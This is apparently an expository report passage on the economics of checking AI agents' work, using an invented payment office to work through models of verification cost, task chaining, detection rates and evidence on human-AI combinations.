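Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this shortage of human attention in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost to automate a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience and on how long it takes to learn the outcome. They call the growing difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify the measurability gap. The verifiable share is the part of agents' work that people can afford to verify.

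The two costs divide work into four regimes, shown here with examples from the payment office.

| Regime | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Low | Affordable | Matching invoices to orders |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Low | Too high | Predicting which suppliers will be reliable in five years |
| Human Artisan Zone | High | Affordable | Persuading an angry supplier to accept a late payment |
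| Pure Tacit Zone | High | Too high | Building up a supplier's goodwill over many years |

The Runaway Risk Zone is the one that grows as AI gets cheaper. Suppose a task costs $2 to run on an AI and $10 of a clerk's time to check. If the AI's price falls to 20 cents, the cost of the task with checking drops by only 15%, from $12 to $10.20, while the cost without checking drops by 90%. Each fall in price therefore makes checking look more expensive relative to running the AI.

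A firm may skip a check that costs less than the harm it prevents, because some of that harm falls on others. If 2% of results are faulty and each fault costs the firm $300, a perfect check saves the firm an average of $6 per result, so the firm loses money if the check costs $10. If each fault also costs customers $700, the same check saves $20 in total. Catalini and colleagues call this harm to others the "Trojan Horse" externality, and expect it to build up unnoticed while measured output rises.

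They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink, because a firm that automates its entry-level jobs trains fewer future experts. Bainbridge reported a similar worry about plant operators. Anthropic's hiring is consistent with this, as the junior share of its new technical hires fell from 27% to 9% between early 2025 and 2026. But the company grew so much that it may still employ more junior staff than before, and it is too early to know whether it will run short of experienced staff.

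The model's weakest assumption is that verification will always be limited by human time. Software can already check many things without a person, such as whether an account number matches the supplier's file or whether a formal mathematical proof is valid, and these checks get cheaper as computing does. Sampling also saves human time. To estimate a fault rate of around 2% to within one percentage point, an office needs to check about 750 randomly chosen payments, whether it makes ten thousand or ten million. The office can then judge whether the system is good enough, although sampling won't stop most individual faults.

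People can also change how they supervise. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. It may be, but users who no longer approve each action have few ways to object except by interrupting, so more interruptions need not mean that they catch more faults.

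Catalini and colleagues recommend better monitoring tools and training to raise the limit on what people can verify, but they warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because both may have the same blind spots. How far that warning applies depends on the kind of check, and automated permission checks for coding agents offer some evidence. The assumption holds up best where nobody can say in advance what a good result looks like, or where the answer arrives years later. Tests can't replace judgement in those cases, just as they couldn't expose the silent defects in the coding experiment.

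The model describes some tasks much better than others. The predicted widening gap is plausible for a five-year forecast of supplier reliability but doubtful for invoice matching, where the effort needed to check the work may fall nearly as fast as the effort needed to do it.

### Choosing tasks that use little attention

For an office, the useful comparison is between the manual work an agent replaces and all the attention the agent requires, including giving instructions, answering questions, switching between tasks and checking results. The figures below are invented.

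| Task | Minutes by hand | Minutes of attention with an agent | Manual minutes replaced per minute of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconcile a month of payments with the bank statement | 240 | 10 | 24 |
| Chase 30 missing invoices | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| Decide whether a new supplier is genuine | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |

The agent can reconcile the payments with few questions, and the clerk can quickly check whether the totals agree and look into any entry that doesn't match. When chasing invoices, the agent asks the clerk many small questions. To check the agent's assessment of a new supplier, the clerk has to repeat most of the calls and searches, so the office gains almost nothing from automating that task and could reasonably leave it with the clerk. The office should automate tasks like reconciliation first, provided the clerk has something worthwhile to do with the time saved.

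An office can also improve the ratio for a task it has already chosen by having the agent ask its questions together. If an agent asks six questions one at a time and the clerk needs three minutes to switch to each, the clerk spends 18 minutes on switching alone. Asking all six at once reduces that to three minutes. It also helps if the agent can work on other parts of the job while its questions are waiting, and if it attaches the evidence the clerk needs to answer each one.

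In long runs, though, an early mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that closes in rapidly on its target while driving into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that misreads its instructions in the second minute of a three-hour job can produce a lot of convincing work before anyone looks. A short check of its plan at the start requires one more interaction from the clerk and may save the whole run. Mistakes are more dangerous when an agent acts as it goes, for example by sending payments, because they do more damage the longer the clerk is occupied with other agents.

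## How automating one task changes the attention left for others

Ranking tasks by how much human attention an agent needs for each one ignores how automating a task affects the rest of the job. If an agent takes over the bank reconciliation, the clerk has more time to vet new suppliers and may vet them better. That improvement can be enough to justify using the agent even if it reconciles payments worse than the clerk did.

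### When the qualities of tasks multiply

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models how automating one task changes the attention left for others in jobs where one weak task spoils the rest. The qualities of the tasks in such a job multiply, so a clerk who vets a supplier perfectly but pays the wrong account achieves nothing. The name comes from a 1993 model of production by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

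The worker in the model divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over a task and performs it at a given quality, the worker spreads the same time over the remaining manual tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

A simple example, not taken from their paper, shows how strong the mechanism can be. A clerk has four tasks, and the quality of each, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of the day the clerk spends on it. The job's output is the product of the four qualities, so the clerk does best by dividing the day equally, which gives each task a quality of 0.25. If a machine takes over one task, the clerk can spend a third of the day on each of the other three, and the quality of each rises by a third. Together, these increases multiply the job's output by (4/3)³, or about 2.37. Output therefore rises overall if the machine's quality is above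 0.25/2.37, or about 0.11.

With *k* manual tasks left, automating one of them raises output if the machine's quality exceeds

(*k* − 1)^(*k*−1) / *k*^*k*

where 0⁰ counts as 1.

| Manual tasks left | Clerk's quality at each | Machine quality needed | Needed quality as a share of the clerk's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

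The last task is the hardest to justify automating because the clerk has no other task to spend the freed time on. The clerk already spends the whole day on this task, so the machine has to match the clerk's best work or the task will be done less well. An office might still automate it to save the clerk's salary, which this comparison leaves out.

The illustration assumes, as Gans and Goldfarb do, that qualities multiply, time is fixed and machines have a given quality. Its thresholds are so low because it also assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. If quality rose with the square root of time instead, making a task twice as good would take four times as long. With four manual tasks, the machine would then need 65% of the clerk's quality, not 42%. If extra time didn't improve the remaining tasks at all, the machine would have to be as good as the clerk. Matching invoice numbers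 may be close to that extreme, since a second look adds little, but vetting a supplier probably improves with another hour of calls.

### What follows for choosing tasks

Gans and Goldfarb show that comparing people and machines task by task is incomplete, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Indices that add up the tasks AI could do in a job have the same problem. When the tasks depend on each other, Gans and Goldfarb argue, these indices overstate how many workers AI will displace.

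A firm may also have to automate several tasks together or none at all, even if machines improve smoothly. This happens in the illustration once machines cost money. Suppose the output of the fully manual job is worth $100 a day, its value rises in proportion to quality, and a machine with a quality of 0.3 costs $220 a day for each task.

| Tasks automated | Value of output | Cost of machines | Left after paying for machines |
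|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 1 | $284 | $220 | $64 |
| 2 | $576 | $440 | $136 |
| 3 | $691 | $660 | $31 |

An office that tried one machine would lose $36 a day and might abandon the idea, even though two machines would leave it $36 better off. A trial on one task can therefore be misleading about whether to automate two.

In the model, partial automation can also raise workers' income. With two machines, a 1% improvement in one of the clerk's own tasks adds about $5.76 a day to the value of output, compared with $1 when all four tasks were manual. The clerk's attention is worth more, though the employer may keep the difference. Gans warns in a later essay on the model, *The Last Ten Per Cent*, that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once an employer could credibly automate the whole job.

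### How checking uses up the gain

So far the machines have needed no attention. Suppose a machine takes over one of the four tasks at a quality of 0.15, and checking its work raises the quality to 0.25, the clerk's old standard. The clerk works eight hours a day and used to spend two of them on each task.

| Minutes a day spent checking | Minutes for each remaining task | Output (fully manual job = 100) |
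|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 142 |
| 24 | 152 | 203 |
| 72 | 136 | 146 |
| 96 | 128 | 121 |
| 120 | 120 | 100 |

A quick check of the machine's work is well worth making. If checking takes more than about 75 minutes, the clerk would do better to skip it and concentrate on the other three tasks. At 120 minutes, checking takes as long as doing the task by hand, so automating the task and checking it gains nothing. In practice, checking may use up more of the day than the minutes spent on it, because switching between agents also takes time.

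Automating a task can also stop workers from learning things that help them with other tasks. A clerk who reconciles payments by hand learns which suppliers often change banks, which helps the clerk spot fraud. *Workflows and Automation* models this kind of learning and concludes that automating the first few tasks in a closely related group adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the rest of the group adds more. This learning effect is another reason to consider related tasks together, but it makes the early gains smaller than the focus mechanism would predict.

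### Checking only the end of a chain

An office can save attention by making one check cover several steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or let AI do it and check the result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again, and the person checks again, until it succeeds. When each check takes *t* minutes and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the step takes an average of *t*/*q* minutes of the person's time.

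The AI can also do several steps in a row, with a person checking only the output of the last. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the expected checking time is the length of one final check divided by the product of the steps' success probabilities.

The figures below come from their three-step example, with invented tasks from the payment office attached and the units read as minutes.

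| Step | By hand | One check | AI succeeds | Expected checking time if the step stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile a supplier's account history | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Decide which disputed charges the office owes | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the settlement letter | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the clerk considers each step separately, the best choice is to do the first two by hand and leave the letter to the AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three steps and the clerk checks only the letter, the expected time is 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes.

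The clerk decides on disputed charges almost twice as fast as the AI, yet the quickest arrangement gives that step to the AI. If the clerk kept it, the AI's steps would no longer run in an unbroken sequence, and the account history the AI produces would need its own 25-minute check. Handing over the decision is worthwhile because it lets a quick check cover the account history, a time-consuming step that the AI does reliably.

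A chain can also remove handovers between people. In the longer-run version of the model, employers choose how to divide steps among workers, and whoever passes work on must spend time explaining it. Demirer and colleagues use this to explain why professors wipe their own blackboards. A lower-paid worker could do it, but finding and instructing one mid-lecture would take longer than wiping the board. If one clerk compiled the histories and another ruled on the charges, a chain that covered both steps would remove the handover between them as well as a check.

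### Faults that the final check can't see

The 15.6-minute figure assumes that the clerk recognises every bad letter. About 26% of attempts at the whole chain succeed, so the clerk reads nearly four letters on average to get a good one. But a letter based on a wrong decision about the charges may still be polite and add up correctly, and nothing in the letter would show that an invoice was missing from the account history.

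Letting the clerk miss some faults changes the result dramatically.

| What the final check catches | Clerk's minutes per accepted letter | Accepted letters with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault | 15.6 | 0% |
| 90% of all faults | 12.1 | 22% |
| 90% of faults in the drafting, 50% of faults from earlier steps | 6.5 | 58% |

The chain looks faster when the clerk catches fewer faulty drafts, because the clerk accepts bad letters instead of asking for new ones. An office that measured only time would therefore prefer the arrangement in the bottom row. If the clerk did the first two steps correctly by hand and caught 90% of faulty drafts, only about 1% of accepted letters would be wrong.

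Most of the risk comes from the middle step, which the AI fails 70% of the time. If it succeeded 90% of the time, the shares of faulty letters in the last two rows would fall to about 3% and 10%. So chaining a step that the AI does slightly worse than a person is much safer than chaining one it usually gets wrong. The model also assumes that retries are independent, but an AI that has misread a contract may well misread it again.

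Adding a check after the middle step would take little extra time. With perfect checking, two checks take 16.7 minutes in total, only about a minute more than one. If the clerk caught 90% of the early faults at that point, at most about 21% of letters would be wrong. That is still far too many for most offices, but it is well below the 58% when half of those faults get past a single final check.

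Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain may take longer to check, but they leave this out of their main model. They point out that chaining still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would on its own. In the example, however, even a small increase in checking time would change the best chain length. If each earlier step added just 16 seconds to the final check, splitting the chain in two would take less time than keeping it whole.

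### Why the order of steps matters

A chain needs neighbouring steps that AI can do, so two jobs with the same steps in a different order can gain different amounts from the same AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with easy and hard steps. An easy step takes eight minutes by hand, or six minutes to check if the AI does it, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. A hard step takes six minutes by hand, and the AI succeeds only 30% of the time. If a job alternates between two easy steps and two hard ones, doing it all by hand is quickest and takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

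Some evidence from actual work fits this pattern. Demirer and colleagues combined data on how people use Anthropic's AI with two sources on the order of tasks: business processes documented by practitioners, and a sequence that a language model generated for each occupation. AI use clustered in consecutive steps more than would be expected by chance. Similar steps were also more likely to involve AI in jobs where the neighbouring steps did. Among jobs with the same share of steps suitable for AI, AI was used less in those where the suitable steps were more scattered.

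Neighbouring steps may share data, software or an enthusiastic worker, so clustering alone doesn't prove that people are doing fewer checks. These data also don't measure how often anyone looked at the output of a middle step, or how many faults got through. The evidence supports the prediction about where people use AI much better than it supports the claim that checking only the final output is safe.

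The payment office should look at the order of the work before choosing which tasks to automate. If clerks can collect all the documents before making any decisions, the AI can do the collecting in one run and a clerk can check the results once.

### What people do with the time they save

The O-ring model assumes that freed time goes to the remaining tasks, but Gans himself lists as an open question whether freed attention improves the quality of those tasks. The four-task illustration shows how much the answer matters. Suppose again that an unchecked machine with a quality of 0.15 takes over one task and frees two hours of the clerk's day.

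| What the clerk does with the two hours | Output of the original job (fully manual = 100) |
|---|---|
| Shares them among the three remaining tasks | 142 |
| Spends them all on one favourite task | 120 |
| Takes breaks, or takes on unrelated work | 60 |

In the bottom row, the remaining tasks are done no better than before, and a machine now does the fourth task worse than the clerk did. The breaks or other work may be valuable in themselves, but the original job is done less well overall.

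People favour tasks they like. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to finish documentation and debugging sooner, then spends the extra time refining a tool that is rewarding to work on. The engineer's payroll record would barely change. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (2026), Gans argues that an employer paying by the hour can't stop workers from spending more time on enjoyable tasks than it wants, and may automate a task partly for that reason.

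Skill may not transfer either. In Empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, the economist Seth Benzell compares the problem to basketball. If height stopped mattering, a tall player could not turn it into agility. Similarly, a clerk who is quick and accurate with figures may gain little from an extra hour of negotiating with suppliers. Benzell's co-host, Andrey Fradkin, replies that automation may increase the rewards for improving the remaining work, which gives people a reason to spend the freed time on it. He accepts that they could take the time as leisure instead.

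Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half reported little or no change. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved more time did not produce noticeably more.

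Suh and Oh conclude that workers spent the saved time mainly on leisure during the working day. Workers who saved time were more satisfied even when their output was the same, which fits this explanation. Breaks and other idle time also rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time at work, but if people actively work for 85% of that time, the rise accounts for only about 40% of the time saved. The rest may have gone into shorter days or other changes that the survey measured poorly.

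The survey measured how much people produced rather than how good their work was, so it doesn't directly test the focus mechanism. A lawyer who wrote the same number of contracts but thought harder about each would show no gain in output. Respondents also had to estimate AI's effects on their own work, and they were using mid-2025 tools, before agents could do many long tasks alone.

Counts, writing for the University of California, describes an eight-month study by Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan at an American technology company with 200 employees. The company offered everyone AI subscriptions but did not require their use, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*. The study found that people worked faster, took on a broader range of tasks and worked through more of the day, often without anyone asking them to. The researchers visited two days a week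 from April to December 2025 and held about forty interviews, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*.

Willison (2026) quotes an extract from the researchers' article that describes how employees spent the time. They wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, ran several agents at once, and revived long-postponed tasks because AI could work on them in the background. These employees spread their attention over more things than before, whereas in the O-ring model automation leaves a worker with fewer manual tasks.

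Some of the revived tasks were probably worth doing. A study of one technology company also can't show how common the pattern is or separate AI's effect from other changes there during the year, and it doesn't measure whether the original work got worse. Still, the behaviour resembles what happened at Anthropic, where a growing share of employees' chats with AI were about managing agents. The Korean workers may have behaved differently because many salaried jobs have a fixed amount of work, while people at a technology company can usually find another project.

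Neither study found that people concentrated on fewer tasks. An office should therefore not accept a machine that performs worse than its clerks in the expectation that other work will improve. Unless the office has a definite use for the freed time, it is safer to require the machine to be about as good as the person, after allowing for the time spent checking.

If the office wants the clerk to spend the two hours vetting suppliers, it can reserve them in the clerk's schedule and not assign new projects during that time. It should also record how long vetting takes and how many bad suppliers the clerk finds, before and after the change. Gans recommends collecting such data on the remaining tasks because payroll records and counts of finished work would not show whether the extra attention had improved those tasks.

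## Comparing the costs of manual work, checked AI and unchecked AI

The payment office can decide how to handle a type of invoice by estimating the average cost per invoice under each arrangement, including labour, software and the harm from mistakes. Inagaki describes a cruder version called economic allocation, which gives a function to a person whenever automating it would cost more than employing someone. He objects that this rule ignores human characteristics and may leave operators unsure what they are responsible for. Including how often the checker catches mistakes in the calculation partly addresses that objection.

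### The cost of one invoice

The calculation needs nine quantities. The values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *m* | Labour to process an invoice by hand | $10 |
| *h* | Share of invoices a clerk gets wrong by hand | 2% |
| *L* | Loss from each mistake that takes effect | $500 |
| *a* | Cost of running the AI on an invoice | $0.10 |
| *e* | Fault rate of the AI | 3% |
| *k* | Labour to check one AI output | $2 |
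| *d* | Detection rate of the checker | Varies |
| *f* | False alarm rate, the share of correct outputs the checker rejects | 0 at first |
| *G* | Cost of each false alarm | $25 |

The average cost of an invoice is then

Manual work: *m* + *hL*

Unchecked AI: *a* + *eL*

Checked AI: *a* + *k* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *e*)*fG*

The last two terms for checked AI are the loss from faults the clerk misses and the cost of stopping good payments. Checked AI is cheaper than unchecked AI when

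*a* + *k* + *e*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *e*)*fG* < *a* + *eL*

and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

*deL* > *k* + (1 − *e*)*fG*.

A check is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than the combined cost of reading and false alarms. With no false alarms, the break-even detection rate is *k*/(*eL*).

| Fault rate and loss per mistake | Manual | Unchecked AI | Checked AI, *d* = 80% | Checked AI, *d* = 5% | Break-even *d* |
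|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, $500 | $20 | $15.10 | $5.10 | $16.35 | 13% |
| 0.5%, $500 | $20 | $2.60 | $2.60 | $4.48 | 80% |
| 0.5%, $50,000 | $1,010 | $250.10 | $52.10 | $239.60 | 0.8% |

In the first row, a careful clerk who catches four faults in five cuts the cost of using the AI by two thirds. A clerk who catches only 5% of faults spends $2 to prevent 75 cents of loss. If the fault rate falls to 0.5%, even the careful clerk prevents barely enough loss to cover the cost of reading.

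When the stakes are high, even a poor check can save more than it costs. In the bottom row, a $2 check that catches 5% of faults prevents $12.50 of expected loss, but $237.50 remains. An office that considered only whether the check paid for itself would keep it and could wrongly believe it was protected.

Unchecked AI is cheaper than manual work when *e* < *h* + (*m* − *a*)/*L*. If each mistake costs $500, the AI can be wrong almost 4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the clerk, because the savings on labour offset the cost of the extra mistakes. If each mistake costs $50,000, the limit is 2.02%, so the AI has to be almost as accurate as the clerk.

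The formula includes no further cost for a caught fault. If the clerk redoes each rejected invoice at the full manual cost of $20, checked AI at 80% detection and a 3% fault rate costs $5.58 instead of $5.10. False alarms can have a much larger effect. If the clerk also rejects 2% of good payments, at a cost of $25 per rejection, the break-even detection rate rises only from 13% to 17% at the higher fault rate, but from 80% to almost 100% at the lower one.

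In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion depends on the miss and false alarm rates of both, the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure.

Whether a person or an AI is cheaper can depend on the prior probability, such as the share of payments that are fraudulent. Suppose a clerk misses 30% of frauds and stops 2% of good payments, while an AI detector misses 10% of frauds and stops 5% of good payments. If a missed fraud costs $500 and a false alarm costs $25, the detector is cheaper when more than about 0.7% of payments are fraudulent, and the clerk is cheaper when fewer are. However, the clerk's advantage assumes they still catch 70% of frauds when fraud is that rare, which is doubtful.

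### A detection rate that changes

An office can't measure *d* once and keep using the result, because people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare, sessions are long or the AI is usually right. It also can't infer *d* from the clerk's accuracy at manual work. The clerk in the example gets 98% of invoices right by hand, but the invoices the AI gets wrong may be harder than average, and a "pay" recommendation may discourage the clerk from checking the invoice.

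In the next table, *d* and *f* change with the fault rate. The clerk is the one from the earlier signal detection example, who has a *d*′ of 2.57 and always sets the threshold that minimises cost. A missed fault costs $500 and a false alarm costs $25.

| Fault rate | Detection rate | Good payments rejected | Loss prevented per invoice | Cost of reading and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 16% | $47.24 | $5.71 |
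| 3% | 86% | 7% | $12.96 | $3.71 |
| 0.5% | 65% | 1.5% | $1.63 | $2.36 |

At a 0.5% fault rate, the check no longer saves more than it costs. Telling the clerk to stay as suspicious as before would make it even less worthwhile. The check would then prevent $2.16 of loss per invoice and cost $3.75, of which about $1.75 would come from stopping 7% of good payments.

A long session can have a similar effect if detection declines over the day. Suppose the fault rate is 0.6%, and the clerk catches 70% of faults in the morning and 53% by late afternoon, with no false alarms. The check prevents $2.10 of loss per invoice at the start of the day and $1.59 at the end. If the decline is steady, the average is about $1.85, which is less than the $2 it costs to read each one. A trial with a fresh clerk would have made the check look profitable.

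The office can also choose how long the clerk spends on each invoice, which changes both *k* and *d*. Suppose a minute of the clerk's time costs $1 and the clerk catches 55% of the remaining faults in each minute of reading. In two minutes, the clerk catches about 80% of the faults.

| Minutes per invoice | Detection rate | Total cost at a 3% fault rate | Total cost at a 0.5% fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
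| 0 | 0% | $15.10 | $2.60 |
| 1 | 55% | $7.85 | $2.23 |
| 2 | 80% | $5.14 | $2.61 |
| 3 | 91% | $4.47 | $3.33 |
| 4 | 96% | $4.72 | $4.20 |

With the less accurate AI, the clerk should read for three minutes. With the more accurate one, a two-minute check saves nothing, but a one-minute check still saves 37 cents. An office that finds its current check too expensive should therefore try a shorter one before it stops checking. In practice, the gains from reading longer probably level off sooner than in this example, because some faults don't show in the documents.

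A clerk's wage may also understate *k*. If the clerk could prevent $6 of loss by spending the same two minutes vetting suppliers, the check costs $6, which raises its break-even detection rate from 13% to 40% at a 3% fault rate.

### Paying for a better AI or for a person

The office could reduce losses by buying a more accurate AI instead of paying someone to check. In Li and colleagues' model, each gain in accuracy costs more than the last, and the firm stops buying accuracy when the next gain would cost more than the labour it saves.

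Li and colleagues calculate how much labour an AI saves by how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose a clerk has to assign an invoice to one of 16 equally likely accounts. Four yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. An AI that narrows the list to two accounts leaves one question, so by this measure it saves three quarters of the clerk's time. For a task with two possible answers, they estimate that a small training effort replaces 80% of the labour and a medium one replaces 91%. With 500 possible answers, the figures are 35% and 75%.

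How much work the firm leaves to people depends heavily on who pays to develop the system. If each firm paid for its own, partial automation would be cheapest for tasks that account for 8.4% of the pay attached to work computer vision could technically do, and full automation would be cheapest for 2.4%. If the whole economy shared each system, full automation would be cheapest for 95.8%. A payment office that rents a general model from an AI company is closer to the shared case, so the rising cost of accuracy gives less reason to expect partial automation to last there.

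Li and colleagues count only the labour saved and leave payoffs that depend on errors to future work. In their estimates for systems shared within an industry, partial automation on average leaves people only about 7% of the visual part of a task. A person with so small a share may find it hard to stay attentive, and the calculation of labour savings would not account for that.

Under the cost formulas, cutting the fault rate from 3% to 2% saves $5 per invoice with unchecked AI, but only $1 if a clerk already catches 80% of faults. If the clerk then becomes less attentive because faults are rarer, and catches only 70% of them, the improvement saves nothing, since the better AI only makes up for the lost attention.

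### Losses that cannot be undone

*L* should be the loss that remains after the office tries to reverse the mistake. If the office can recall nine in ten wrong payments at no cost, a $500 mistake costs $50 on average. At a 3% fault rate, even a perfect $2 check would prevent an average loss of only $1.50.

In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) sort tasks by risk and complexity. They would let AI work alone on simple tasks whose errors are minor and easy to reverse, but want strict human oversight of high-risk tasks, even simple ones such as dispensing medication. The formulas support putting more effort into oversight when *L* is high. But an overseer can still miss faults when the stakes are high, so sorting tasks by risk alone can lead to checks that catch very few errors.

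Averages are also a poor guide when one mistake could ruin the office. Suppose one payment in a million would cause a $2 million loss that bankrupts it. The expected loss is $2 per payment, so a $2 check that catches 80% of these mistakes costs more than the $1.60 it saves on average. But an office that makes 100,000 payments a year has roughly a 10% chance of bankruptcy each year without the check and a 2% chance with it. It might reasonably pay for the check for the same reason people buy insurance. Sheridan and Parasuraman also considered criteria other than expected value.

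### Faults that occur together

The AI's faults may come in groups. If it misreads one supplier's new invoice format, it may get 30 payments wrong in a morning. A clerk who has an independent 5% chance of noticing each fault has a 79% chance of noticing at least one. A weak check can therefore be quite useful against repeated faults, provided the clerk recognises the pattern in time to stop the other payments. But if all the wrong payments look equally convincing, the clerk may miss all 30 for the same reason.

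The clerk's mistakes can also coincide with the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one flag is available, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

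That confidence depends almost entirely on their errors being independent. Suppose that whenever one of them wrongly flags a healthy patient, the other also does so half the time, while their detections of real cases remain independent. A patient flagged by both then has only about a 9% chance of being ill. Likewise, if a clerk and an AI both read the same forged letterhead, their agreement might add little evidence.

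*Systems with Human Monitors* models a person and an automated alarm as two partly correlated sources of evidence. It found that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the pair, and that the pair's performance depends strongly on how the person responds to alarms. An office should therefore test the AI and the clerk together, because good results from testing them separately do not show how well the check will work.

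### An uncertain fault rate

A trial that finds no faults may still leave *e* uncertain. If the office examines 200 AI decisions and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. With a $500 loss per fault, a $2 check that catches 80% of faults pays when the fault rate exceeds 0.5%. The office would need to examine about 600 decisions without finding a fault to conclude that the rate is below that. With a $50,000 loss, the threshold falls to 0.005%, and the office would need about 60,000.

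Using the most likely fault rate can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the office thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time and a 10% chance that it is wrong 10% of the time. The weighted average is 1.09%. At that rate, the 80% check prevents an average of $4.36 of loss per invoice, so it is worth having even though the AI is probably very good. The office can drop the check later if the clerk finds few mistakes. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, it would make about 20 mistakes in 200 invoices, and the clerk would catch about 16 of them.

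An office can judge whether a check is worth its cost without knowing *e* or *d* separately. The benefit of a check is *deL*, and *de* is the share of invoices on which the clerk catches a fault. If the clerk catches five faults per 1,000 invoices, the check prevents $2,500 of loss and costs $2,000 in reading time, so it pays if false alarms are rare. But the same catch rate could come from a system that makes few faults, most of which the clerk catches, or from one that makes many, most of which the clerk misses.

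| Fault rate | Detection rate | Faults caught per 1,000 | Faults missed per 1,000 | Cost of checked AI per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625% | 80% | 5 | about 1 | $2.73 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 | 95 | $49.60 |

In the top row, checked AI is cheapest. In the bottom row, manual work costs $20, less than half as much as checked AI. To find out which row applies, the office has to re-examine some payments the clerk approved.

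### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

Many studies compare people using AI with people working alone. This helps in choosing between checked AI and manual work, but it can't show whether the person improves on the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI 69% and the AI alone 73%. Using AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone.

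Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* to see whether this was typical. Afroogh and colleagues report the results below, which compare each combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Hedges' *g* measures the gap between the two averages in standard deviations.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
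|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

In experiments from 2020 to 2023, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Combinations also showed gains in tasks that involved creating something. Most of the AI tested was not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction, which left open whether newer systems would do better.

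Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory.

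Only 54 of the 451 experiments supplied results for the AI alone, so the comparison most relevant to removing a checker has the least evidence. The experiments also varied widely. The standard is slightly unfair to the combination, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by chance. A small loss in average accuracy can also be worth accepting if the person stops the most expensive mistakes. The results are good evidence that a human check doesn't always help, but they don't give the value of *d* for a particular office.

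The form of the interaction may explain some of the variation. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone answered 71% correctly. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and the pairs did better than GPT-4o alone. A much weaker model, which scored 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

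Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to 1,621 people who had received advice and an explanation from an AI but could not reply to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people working alone. This arrangement is closer to that of a clerk who sees "pay" and clicks "approve", so how well clerks spot faults without AI may be a poor basis for estimating *d*.

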